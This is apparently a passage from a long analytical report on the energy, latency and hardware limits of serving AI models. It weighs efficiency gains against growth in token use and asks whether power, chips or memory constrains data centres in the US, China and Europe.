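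Once the hardware is fast enough, battery life becomes the next limit. At 25.5 joules per image, processing ten images a second would take 255 watts and drain a 50 Wh battery in 12 minutes. Duan and colleagues suggest reusing the previous result when an image has hardly changed. Doing this for nine out of ten images would save 90% of this energy and give the model more time for each image it does process.

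With voice, the difficulty is starting to speak promptly. People take in only about 3 tokens per second by ear, so almost any server can keep up once the model has started. Ehsani and colleagues cite research that people notice delays of more than 200 ms, and SemiAnalysis points out that delays are especially obvious with OpenAI's GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time.

In 200 ms, a model can write about 7 tokens at 36 tokens per second, or 150 tokens at 750 tokens per second. A voice assistant that has to reason before it speaks therefore needs very fast generation, and latency is its first limit. One that replies without reasoning can generate tokens much more slowly, so its operator can serve it from ordinary batches, and the first limit is again the site's chips or power.

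### Paying for speed

Some customers pay for speeds far above reading speed. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal $25 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic now charges less, at $40 for fast mode on the newer Opus 5.5 and $80 on Fable 5.2, for speeds up to 2.5 times the standard. OpenAI offers a similar speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 99% guarantee of more than 80 tokens per second (*Fast mode for API Customers*).

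SemiAnalysis takes these products as proof that users will pay more for speed. The price lists support this, though they don't show how much of the companies' traffic uses the fast modes. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid code changes, and standard speed for batch processing and long unattended tasks, which suggests that the demand comes from particular kinds of work.

The extra energy needed for a 2.5-fold speed-up depends on the starting speed. In the worked example, going from 36 to 90 tokens per second doubles the energy per token, while going from 50 to 125 raises it about 40-fold, because 125 is close to the fastest the rack can go without speculative decoding. Customers who pay for speed therefore push a service towards the point where extra power no longer helps.

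OpenAI has gone beyond that point by changing the hardware. Its *Ultrafast mode preview* (August 2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed. The GPU racks in the previous section reached at most 350 tokens per second, on a different model. Ultrafast runs on Cerebras chips, which keep data in memory on the chip itself. SemiAnalysis puts each chip's memory bandwidth at 21 petabytes per second, more than 300 times that of a server with eight B200 GPUs.

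OpenAI has tested Ultrafast with companies in coding, commerce, financial research and customer support. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI also expects uses in voice and security response. Access is limited to selected customers and will widen "as capacity grows". The supply of fast hardware seems to be the main constraint on this service.

Other companies get more speed from the GPUs they already own. Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT, the software that runs decode as one continuous program, for their fast services. SemiAnalysis argues that this is more flexible than buying dedicated chips, because an operator can move GPUs between fast and standard service from hour to hour. With dedicated chips, the operator has to guess demand for fast service when ordering.

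The table gives the verdict for each kind of use and the conditions that would reverse it.

| Use | Latency target | Energy or power limit | Binds first | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a phone, laptop or robot | 5 to 12 tokens/s for reading | Battery of about 13 to 50 Wh; shell below 42 °C | Battery or heat, in constant use | A model with 8 billion weights or more on a phone, or a slow, very low-power chip |
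| Data-centre chat | Start within about 1.3 s, then 12 to 35 tokens/s | Site power | Chips or power | Long hidden reasoning before the answer |
| Coding agents | Total time per task, often many minutes | Site power | Memory on each machine, then chips or power across the site | A developer waiting for each result |
| Overnight batch jobs | Finished by morning | Site power | Chips or power | A chain of more than about a million tokens that the model must write in sequence |
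| Live voice and machine control | About 200 ms to start speaking; 100 ms per image at ten images a second | Site power for voice, battery for robots | Latency | Hardware or a model fast enough to meet the deadline, after which power or the battery binds |

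## Efficiency gains against growth in use

A site that serves chat, coding agents or overnight jobs eventually runs short of chips or power. How soon it runs short of power depends on how much token use grows each year and how much the energy per token falls.

### The growth identity

Power is the number of tokens produced per second multiplied by the energy per token. Over any period, therefore,

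growth in power = growth in tokens × change in energy per token

where each term is the new value divided by the old one. If the number of tokens quadruples and the energy per token halves, power doubles. The identity is true by definition, so it can't show what caused the growth, but it does show how large an efficiency gain has to be.

Google's monthly token count rose from 9.7 trillion in 2024 to roughly 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to its chief executive in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). The count rose about 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. To keep its power use level over the latest year, Google would have had to cut the energy per token by 85%.

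Google has published a matching energy figure only for the earlier year, when the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold, according to Elsworth and colleagues. Token count grew 49-fold, so power would have risen by about half (49/33 ≈ 1.5). This estimate is rough because the token count covers all of Google's products, including Search, while the energy figure is per prompt and covers only the Gemini app.

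### Where the gains come from

New chips are the most visible source of savings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) compares Nvidia's H100 with the H200, a chip of the same generation with more and faster memory. On three small Llama models giving very short answers, the H200 used 16 to 39% less energy per token. The saving was smallest with 16 requests and longer prompts, a heavier load that is closer to commercial service. Moving from the H100 to the B200, a full generation newer, saved a median of 35% at matched latency. Google says its latest TPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt, presumably compared with the previous generation.

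Smaller number formats also reduce energy use. FP8 saved an average of 27% in Yang and Armour's tests and a median of 11% in Chung and colleagues' tests with batches of 65 to 256 requests. Four-bit formats may save more. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* lists about 3.5 joules per token for a model of roughly 65 billion weights in a 16-bit format and 1.2 joules in a 4-bit one. These figures come from separate studies with different software and workloads, so they are better evidence that 4-bit formats save energy than of how much they save. Going from 16 bits to 4 removes three quarters of the weight bytes, which leaves much less for later formats to remove.

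Model design has produced larger energy savings, such as the 3.56-fold saving Chung and colleagues found for a mixture-of-experts model over a dense model of similar size. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) estimates that mixture-of-experts models save two- to threefold over dense models of similar accuracy.

Compressing the KV cache saves the most energy when histories are long. The position paper on energy-to-token production lists about 1.1 joules per token with an early DeepSeek compression method and 3.5 without it, though the batch also grew from 8 to 24. It also cites DeepSeek's own report that V4's cache is about 10% the size of its predecessor's. In the worked example of the Token-Energy Law from Niu and colleagues, shrinking the cache to a tenth would lower the energy per token by about 18% with 6,000 earlier tokens. With 150,000 earlier tokens, it would fall by 77%, from about 1.9 to 0.43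 joules, not counting any gain in speed.

Better serving software can cut energy use on machines the operator already owns. On a server with four H100s, *TokenPowerBench* found that the specialised programs TensorRT-LLM and vLLM used 25 to 40% less energy per token than the general-purpose Transformers library. These savings tend to come early in a chip's life. Patel and colleagues report that throughput per B200 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, while the older H200 did not improve with TensorRT-LLM because it was already close to its theoretical peak.

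Suppose an operator made all four kinds of change: from H100s to B200s, from 16-bit weights to FP8, from a dense model to a mixture of experts, and from Transformers to vLLM. If the savings multiplied, energy per token would fall about 11-fold. The identity then gives these changes in power over a year, using Google's latest token growth and a round tenfold figure from Epoch AI, discussed below:

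| Change in energy per token | Power if tokens grow 6.7-fold | Power if tokens grow 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 35% lower (new chips only) | 4.3 times as much | 6.5 times as much |
| 11-fold lower (all four changes) | 0.6 times as much | 0.9 times as much |

The bottom row is optimistic because the savings come from separate tests and may overlap, and because an operator can't replace all its chips in a year. An operator can also switch to a mixture of experts or to better software only once, and large operators have probably done both already. They would need new savings to repeat an 11-fold gain the next year.

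### Fifty times or 35 per cent

Chip makers advertise much larger gains. In February 2026, Nvidia reported that its GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times more throughput per megawatt than its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The median saving of 35% that Chung and colleagues measured between the H100 and the B200 corresponds to only about 1.5 times more tokens per joule. Both results can be right, because the tests differ in almost every respect:

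| | SemiAnalysis data behind Nvidia's claim | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result reported | The largest gain | The median of 72 comparisons |
| Speed per user at which the gain applies | High, with the largest gains near 116 tokens/s | 4, 10 and 20 tokens/s |
| Number format | 4-bit on the new chips, 8-bit on the old | The same on both |
| New system | A rack of 72 linked chips | A server with up to 8 chips |
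| Software | Prefill and decode on separate chips, with speculative decoding | vLLM on one server |
| Power | What the site must set aside | What the GPUs drew |

The measured efficiency gain of a newer machine over an older one depends most on the speed per user. Near the older machine's top speed, the newer one may still have room for large batches, so the ratio between their efficiencies becomes very large. Beyond that speed, the older machine can't run and there is no ratio to calculate. In the data of Patel and colleagues, the new racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper at 40 tokens per second per user and 65 times as many at 116.

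Number format explains a smaller part of the gain. At 116 tokens per second, a GB300 using 4-bit numbers produced up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100 using 8-bit numbers. When both chips used 8-bit numbers, the largest gain was 65-fold. A GB300 needs about 1.5 times as much power as an H100 by SemiAnalysis' all-in figures, so a 100-fold gain per chip would be roughly 65-fold per megawatt, broadly in line with Nvidia's figure.

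The size of the rack matters mainly at moderate speeds, since the small batches used at high speeds fit in an ordinary server. The effect of software is harder to isolate, because SemiAnalysis used most of the same techniques on the H100. However, Nvidia says that improvements to TensorRT-LLM alone raised the GB200's performance up to fivefold in four months for fast services.

The 50-fold figure therefore reflects a real gain, at least for fast services running very large models. SemiAnalysis had criticised Nvidia's 2024 promise of a 30-fold gain because Nvidia compared a poorly configured H200 system with a reasonably configured GB200 one. When SemiAnalysis later ran its own tests against a well-tuned H100 system, the gain per chip exceeded 30-fold.

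Forecasting total power use requires the average efficiency gain across all traffic, which is much lower than the maximum. Nvidia's maximums also vary with the model and the test. In August 2026, Nvidia said the GB300's advantage over the H200 per megawatt was up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded coding-agent sessions, up to 40 times for DeepSeek R1 with fixed-length prompts, and about 80 times for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

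Reported gains for the next generation vary just as much. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on coding-agent sessions. Nvidia made those measurements itself, at 160 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. CoreWeave reports a tenfold gain over Blackwell racks on DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues found only about a twofold gain over the GB300 below 100 tokens per second per user. Multiplying the best figures for successive generations would combine results from different speeds and greatly exaggerate the saving for an ordinary chat service.

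### How fast use is growing

Google's token count rose partly because more people used its products and each person used them more. The Gemini app grew from 400 million to over 900 million monthly users in the year to May 2026, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so the average user sent about three times as many. Outside developers using Google's models through its APIs accounted for about 19 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of the total. Google's own developer tools went from half a trillion tokens a day in March to over three trillion in May, still only about 3% of the total.

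Other counts show fast growth. The position paper on energy-to-token production cites a figure of about 140 trillion tokens a day for China in March 2026, around 1,000 times the early 2024 level. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, about four times Google's traffic at the time.

Epoch AI concludes from the Google and Exponential View figures that demand is growing about tenfold a year. It estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more chips and the chips improve. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow 2.9-fold a year.

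The date when demand would overtake capacity is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It estimates capacity at the end of 2025 at 500 million to 20 billion, depending on prompt length. The capacity estimate counts only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. At the highest demand and lowest capacity in these ranges, demand was already eight times capacity. At the opposite extremes, capacity was 100 times demand, a margin that would last about four years at those growth rates. If demand grows 6.7-fold a year instead, as Google's token count did, that margin would last almost seven years.

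The two growth rates also measure different things. Capacity growth is calculated for a model of fixed size, a trillion weights in Epoch AI's example. The token counts cover models of every size, and operators may have moved much of the traffic to smaller ones. The counts also combine prompt tokens with output tokens, which usually take much more energy each. Token use could therefore grow tenfold while the work the chips do grows much less. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know the mix of models and that changing prices affected demand. It still thinks demand is probably growing faster than capacity, partly because coding agents use long contexts.

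### The rebound argument

The rebound argument holds that better efficiency may not reduce energy use, because it encourages people to use more. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

1. Better chips, software and models lower the energy per token.
2. A token then costs less to produce.
3. Operators pass the saving on through lower prices, higher usage limits or new free features.
4. People respond by using so many more tokens that total energy use rises.

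When a gain in efficiency increases total energy use, economists call the result the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. A partial rebound requires less growth in use, because the extra use cancels only some of the energy saving.

There is strong evidence that energy per token has fallen, but the link to cost is less direct because electricity makes up a small part of the price of a token. At 1 joule per token, a million output tokens use 0.28 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 3 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI gives a price of $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, so halving the electricity bill would hardly change the price. But improvements that save energy often also let each chip produce more tokens, which lowers the cost much more. Nvidia, for example, reports a cost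 per token up to 35 times lower alongside its 50-fold gain per megawatt.

Operators have passed on some of these savings. OpenAI's GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been, according to Epoch AI, while most subscription prices stayed the same. An operator already short of capacity has less reason to cut prices.

The effect on total energy use depends on how strongly people respond to prices. Suppose the price falls in proportion to the energy per token, and use rises as the price to the power −η, where η (eta) is the price elasticity of demand. If the energy per token falls to a fraction f of its old value, the number of tokens grows by a factor of f^(−η), and total energy use changes by a factor of

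f × f^(−η) = f^(1 − η)

When energy per token halves, f is 0.5, and the results are these:

| Elasticity (η) | Tokens | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 50% lower |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 29% lower |
| 1 | twice as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 41% higher |

The strong form of the rebound argument holds only if elasticity is above 1. A company that spends a fixed budget on tokens has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it buys twice as many when the price halves. Pichai says many companies had used up their annual token budgets by May, which suggests that at least some customers would spend any saving on more tokens. But this is an anecdote from a seller of tokens, and a company could also keep the money.

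### Growth that would have happened anyway

Total growth in tokens doesn't measure the rebound from better efficiency, because much of that growth has causes other than price. New models can do work that older ones could not do at any price. Google also added AI summaries to its search results, where they reach over 2.5 billion people a month at no charge. Growth of either kind counts as a rebound only if lower costs led to it. Lower costs may well have influenced Google's decision to offer the summaries, but the user numbers don't show how much.

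Measuring the rebound requires estimating how many tokens people would have used if efficiency had not improved. The cleanest evidence would come from a price cut on an unchanged model while competing prices and products stayed the same. Such cases are rare because the market changes every few weeks.

If Google's energy per token had stayed the same in the year to May 2025, its 49-fold rise in tokens would have needed 49 times as much power, which no company could have obtained in a year. Better models may have created the demand, but Google could not have met it without better efficiency. Epoch AI says efficiency gains have arguably made the rapid growth in tokens possible.

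Whether a saving turns into extra use therefore depends on which limit binds:

- At a site that is short of power and has users waiting, every joule saved goes into more tokens. Energy use stays at the limit, so the rebound is 100% even if prices do not change.
- At a site that is short of chips, a change that lowers each chip's power draw without raising its output saves energy. A change that makes each chip faster yields more tokens and may save none.
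- At a site with chips and power to spare, the saving is real except for any extra use that lower prices encourage.

### Could efficiency outrun demand?

The rebound argument does not show that energy use must keep rising. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Google's tokens grew more slowly than that, by 6.7-fold, after growing 49-fold the year before. Growth in the number of users must also slow, since a feature that already reaches 2.5 billion people can't gain many times that number. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly.

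If people kept asking for the same things, efficiency gains would probably outweigh growth in use. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But people are moving to heavier tasks such as video generation, reasoning and agents, which the IEA says can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Agents can also work while nobody is reading, which removes a natural limit on use. Google's Gemini Spark, an agent announced in May 2026, runs around the clock.

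Despite efficiency gains, data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those that focus on AI used 50% more, according to the IEA. If the energy per task had fallen tenfold across all AI work, a 50% rise in electricity would mean 15 times as many tasks. The IEA says the number of active users at major providers rose threefold, so each user would have needed to run five times as many tasks. This is possible, but more likely the tenfold fall applies to a given task, while the average task came to need more computation. AI-focused data centres also train models, which uses electricity but does not add to the counts of users or tasks.

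The growth identity gives a rough estimate of the average efficiency gain. If tokens grew between 6.7-fold and tenfold while electricity use rose by half, energy per token fell by a factor of about 4 to 7. This assumes that training's share of the electricity stayed the same and that token counts for slightly different periods are comparable. The estimated gain is much larger than the saving from one new chip generation at matched latency, but smaller than the tenfold fall per task.

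A tenfold fall in energy per task each year is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's own projection that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. Together, they would imply about 300,000 times as many tasks in 2030 as in 2025. The projection makes more sense if efficiency improves more slowly or tasks continue to become more computationally demanding.

The 50% rise in electricity use may reflect limits on supply as well as demand. The IEA describes shortages of memory, chips and grid connections across the industry. Where operators were short of equipment or power, their electricity use rose only as fast as they could add capacity. With a larger efficiency gain in 2025, they might have generated more tokens without using less electricity.

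## Whether power, chips or memory is the scarce input

An operator that has users waiting but can easily meet its latency target may be short of accelerators, or the memory that goes into them, rather than electricity. A single operator that knows how many chips it has installed and how much power each draws can multiply the two to check whether electricity is the limit. For the industry as a whole, the evidence comes from electricity statistics, order books and what executives tell investors.

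The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP. Companies with budgets of that size can outbid almost anyone, so inputs that take years to make, build or connect usually limit them more than money does.

### Four meanings of a power shortage

People who say AI is short of power may mean the electricity a country generates over a year, the power available when demand peaks, a particular site's grid connection, or a finished building with power and cooling.

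Annual energy is the least scarce of these inputs. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global demand. That is an average draw of 55 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030. These figures cover all computing, not just AI. Global electricity demand grew 3% in 2025, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Growth at that rate adds roughly 800 TWh in one year, and the IEA expects data centres to add a little more than half that amount over five years.

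Power is scarcer at peak demand than over a whole year, because a grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. S&P Global reports that American coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants ran at 50 to 55% of their capacity on average over the past decade. They could generate much more over a year, but they have little to add on a summer afternoon when most of them are already running. The magazine Works in Progress reports that ERCOT, which runs the grid that supplies 90% of Texas's electricity, forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, failed in 2025 to buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand.

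A region with enough power stations may still lack the lines and transformers to supply a new site. Before anyone connects large equipment, the grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States is short of connections, not energy. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Although those waits are for generators, they also delay the supply that new data centres need.

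A company can have a contract for grid power but nowhere to install its accelerators. Accelerators need a "warm shell", the industry's term for a hall with working transformers, power distribution and cooling.

| What is short | Measured in | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual energy | TWh per year | More fuel, or longer running hours at existing plants |
| Peak power | GW at the busiest hour | New plants, batteries, or customers who cut their use at peaks |
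| Grid connection | GW at one site, and months of waiting | Lines, transformers, faster studies, or generators on the site |
| Powered building | Megawatts of finished space | Construction, electrical equipment and cooling |

### The case that power binds

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (March 2025) starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The best-known evidence came later that year, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast with Sam Altman that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reports. More chips would not help a company in that position.

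Nadella said that Microsoft could not finish buildings fast enough in places close to power, and that it lacked warm shells. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in October 2025 that the company had spent the past few years short of "the space or the power", not of processors, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Both remarks suggest a shortage of buildings and power connections, but they don't show that the United States generates too little electricity.

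Gillett quotes the heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI making the same point, but their remarks are weaker evidence about inference. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says every future data centre will be power-limited, which is also a reason to buy Nvidia's newest and most efficient chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI has an interest in public support for new power stations. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was talking about training clusters, which need a lot of power in one place. An operator can spread inference over many smaller sites if the network delay fits within the latency target.

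Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. The agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the six main bottlenecks on a scale of years. Four are in the electricity system: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The other two are memory and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processor and memory in one module.

Connection queues are a poor measure of how much power the industry needs. McKinsey's *Powering AI* calculates that requests from large customers add up to nine times the roughly 120 GW of growth it projects by 2030. Developers apply in several places to see which offers power first, and some reserve a place in the queue to sell it. Even contracted and high-confidence projects come to about twice the projection. The IEA adds that data centres fill up gradually and operators often request a larger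 connection than they need at first, so some reserved capacity goes unused.

An inflated queue still causes delays. Grid operators generally take requests in the order they arrive, as Gillett describes, so a company with finished plans and chips on order can wait behind projects that nobody will build.

### Generators on the site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity. In the United States, many plan to burn natural gas next to the data centre. The IEA's satellite tracking indicates that about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The agency estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

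On-site power needs more equipment than the same supply from a grid because an isolated site has to keep its own spare generators, while a grid can cover the failure of one plant with output from many others. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre demands, so a 100 MW site needs generators rated at 130 to 170 MW. If the estimate of 15 to 27 GW refers to generator ratings, that capacity would support only about 9 to 21 GW of demand.

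AI servers are also hard for a small power plant to supply, because their load can swing by more than half of its rated maximum within a second. That is much faster than a turbine can follow, so the site needs batteries to absorb the changes. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

On-site generation may not save time. The developer avoids the wait for a grid connection but has to wait for turbines instead, and overbuilding lengthens that wait. The IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for data centres at scale, and says most operators still prefer a grid connection.

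### The case for chips and memory

An accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The IEA says a shortage of this memory developed in the six months before its 2026 report, and it expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The shortage matters especially for inference because both speed and batch size depend on memory.

Newer accelerators use more high-bandwidth memory per chip. According to Epoch AI's hardware figures, a rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of it, and a rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7. A fixed supply of memory is therefore enough for about a third fewer GB300s than GB200s. Token output would fall by less than the number of chips, since each GB300 can hold a larger batch.

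The shortage has raised prices. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July 2026 that higher prices for memory and other components would add $20 billion to the company's capital spending that year. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) gives the new total as $220 billion. Jassy expected Amazon to remain short of capacity in 2026, and probably in 2027, despite this spending. Microsoft also reported higher component prices in its results that month.

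Processors are scarce too, although production is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, to Amazon's decision to start selling its own AI chips.

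Amazon's rate of chip installation is evidence against a general inability to find power. In October 2026, Jassy told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking up the capacity almost immediately (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, Amazon would install about 2.25 million chips a year, which would need 2.3 to 4.5 GW at 1 to 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, so a year of Amazon's installations would need the equivalent of 8 to 15% of that. Some of the new chips may replace old ones and reuse their power.

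### The price of getting power sooner

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck for AI in America than people think. The relative cost of chips and electricity partly supports that view.

Epoch AI says AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. If a GB200 costs $40,000 and lasts five years, that is $8,000 a year. SemiAnalysis puts its all-in power use at 1.87 kW, so running constantly it would use about 16,400 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $1,640 at 10 cents each. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost of the chip and its power by 17%, from $9,640 to $11,280.

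An idle chip costs far more than expensive electricity. If a chip would earn just enough to cover its purchase and its normal power bill, leaving it unused for a year wastes $8,000, or 49 cents per kilowatt-hour it would have used. The owner would gain from running it at any electricity price up to about 59 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly six times the normal price. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* makes the related argument that AI companies now care much more about getting power quickly than about having it without interruption.

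This reasoning works better for one company than for the industry. A rich buyer can outbid another for a turbine, but that doesn't increase the total supply. Higher prices increase supply only as manufacturers expand or someone brings unused equipment into service, and both may add little within a year or two.

### Spare power outside peak hours

A grid with enough power plants to meet demand in its busiest hour has spare capacity at most other times. Data centres that can cut their use at peaks could draw on that spare capacity before anyone builds a new plant.

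Suppose a region can reliably supply 100 GW, and its existing customers use at most 95 GW, and more than 90 GW for only 100 hours a year. If new data centres add 10 GW of demand, supply falls short only during those 100 hours. In the worst of them, the data centres would have to cut their demand by 5 GW, or half. Even if they cut that much in all 100 hours, they would lose less than 0.6% of their annual electricity. If they couldn't cut their demand at all, the region could accept only 5 GW of new data centres.

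CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, says this could allow far more data-centre capacity with little new grid investment, and that power and technology companies have formed a consortium to develop it. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer faster "non-firm" connections to customers who accept occasional cuts in supply.

A loose latency target makes such cuts easier to accept. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* summarises the findings of an advisory board to the US energy secretary, which says operators can route some inference to regions where the grid is under less strain, with little effect on users when latency is not critical. Overnight jobs can wait, and the tests by Li and colleagues showed that a service with many flexible customers can absorb deep cuts in power. A service whose users are waiting for live answers can cut its power less, and its busiest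 hours may coincide with those of the grid.

Flexibility also helps only with peak power and, in part, with grid connections. A company that agrees to switch off for 100 hours a year still needs a building and a power line to the site. The same advisory board found that flexible loads do not remove the need for firm power, meaning power that is available whenever customers want it.

### How the shortage has moved since 2023

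In 2023, buyers usually complained about chips, and could wait many months for Nvidia's H100. Hood's account of the past few years suggests that Microsoft's experience was different, perhaps because such a large customer could get chips ahead of smaller ones.

By October 2024, Nadella was blaming slow construction. ITPro's *Data center constraints pinch as Microsoft reports soaring AI demand* reports that he called power a short-term constraint and expected supply and demand to come closer together in the second half of the fiscal year, which ended in June 2025. They did not, and a few months later he spoke of chips in storage.

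During 2026, memory and other components became a larger part of the problem. Microsoft spent about two thirds of its $41 billion of capital expenditure in the June quarter on short-lived assets, mainly processors. In July, Hood told investors that demand still exceeded supply but did not say whether power or chips accounted for the gap. Microsoft presumably had somewhere to install the processors it bought, though their large share of spending could also reflect high chip prices.

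Growth rates suggest that power could become the tighter limit again. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that the power the chips need rises 1.9-fold a year. Construction has roughly kept pace so far. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of AI-focused sites more than tripled in 18 months, or about doubled each year.

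The IEA projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, which implies growth of only about 25% a year. If use grew 1.9-fold a year, it would triple in less than two years. The projection will be too low unless chip production slows sharply or many chips have no power. The IEA expects bottlenecks in both chip and power supply to restrain growth until 2030, and says growth could be faster afterwards.

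Limits on power also increase demand for new chips. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 and estimates that they provide about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. By SemiAnalysis' all-in power figures, they need about 6.7 GW, or 22% of the 30 GW that AI data centres could draw. An operator with a fixed grid connection can therefore raise output substantially by replacing older chips, as long as it can buy the replacements. A shortage of power at many sites would then show up as a shortage of the newest chips.

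### The United States, China and Europe

American operators have the best access to advanced chips and face the clearest difficulties with grid connections and peak power. Their remedies, such as generating power from gas on site, are consistent with those difficulties. Opposition to new data centres, including construction bans in some places, causes further delays.

In China, the order appears to be reversed. Rui Ma, who writes about Chinese technology, cites figures showing that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in a year while the United States added 51 GW. OpenAI had urged the US government to aim for 100 GW a year. The new capacity serves the whole economy, and the ratio exaggerates the difference in usable energy because a gigawatt of solar panels generates much less over a year than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear plants. But after touring Chinese AI centres in 2025, Ma reported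 that people there treated the availability of energy "as a given" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Chinese operators rely heavily on domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Together with China's ample supply of electricity, this gap suggests that chips are the limit, although a comparison of two sites can't show on its own why one is smaller. Cheap and plentiful power also helps operators make up for chips that use more energy per token by running more of them, if they can get enough chips.

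There is less evidence for Europe, and most of it concerns the grid. The IET reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could together need 50 GW, compared with the country's current peak demand of 45 GW. If British developers inflate their plans as much as the ones McKinsey studied, actual needs would be nearer 6 GW, which would still be a large addition to the grid. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* reports that Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, an academic at University College Dublin, attributes the shortage to large sites growing faster than local grids and permits can follow, and not to an absolute lack of electricity. None of these sources shows how many chips European operators could buy if the connections were ready.

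### Evidence that would settle the question

Public statements that demand exceeds supply are compatible with any shortage. Several observations would separate them:

| Observation | If power or buildings bind | If chips or memory bind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | The stock grows | Operators install chips as soon as they arrive |
| Powered halls | Full | Partly empty |
| Rent for powered space | Well above the cost of building it | Close to the cost of building it |
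| Resale price of a chip not yet installed | Falls | At or above the maker's price |
| Rental price of a running GPU | High | High |

The last row shows why GPU rental prices, the easiest of these to observe, are little help in identifying the scarce input. A customer who rents a running GPU pays for the chip, the building and the electricity together, so a shortage of any of them raises the price. Hood correctly cited spot-market prices as a sign that capacity is short, but the shortage could be in any of these inputs.

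Chips in storage are better evidence, but only if we know how many there are and how long they have been there, and Nadella gave neither figure. At Amazon's rate of one chip every 14 seconds, a routine month between delivery and installation would keep about 185,000 chips in storage even without a power shortage. A stock that keeps growing for several quarters, at a company with customers waiting, would be much stronger evidence that power or buildings are the scarce input.

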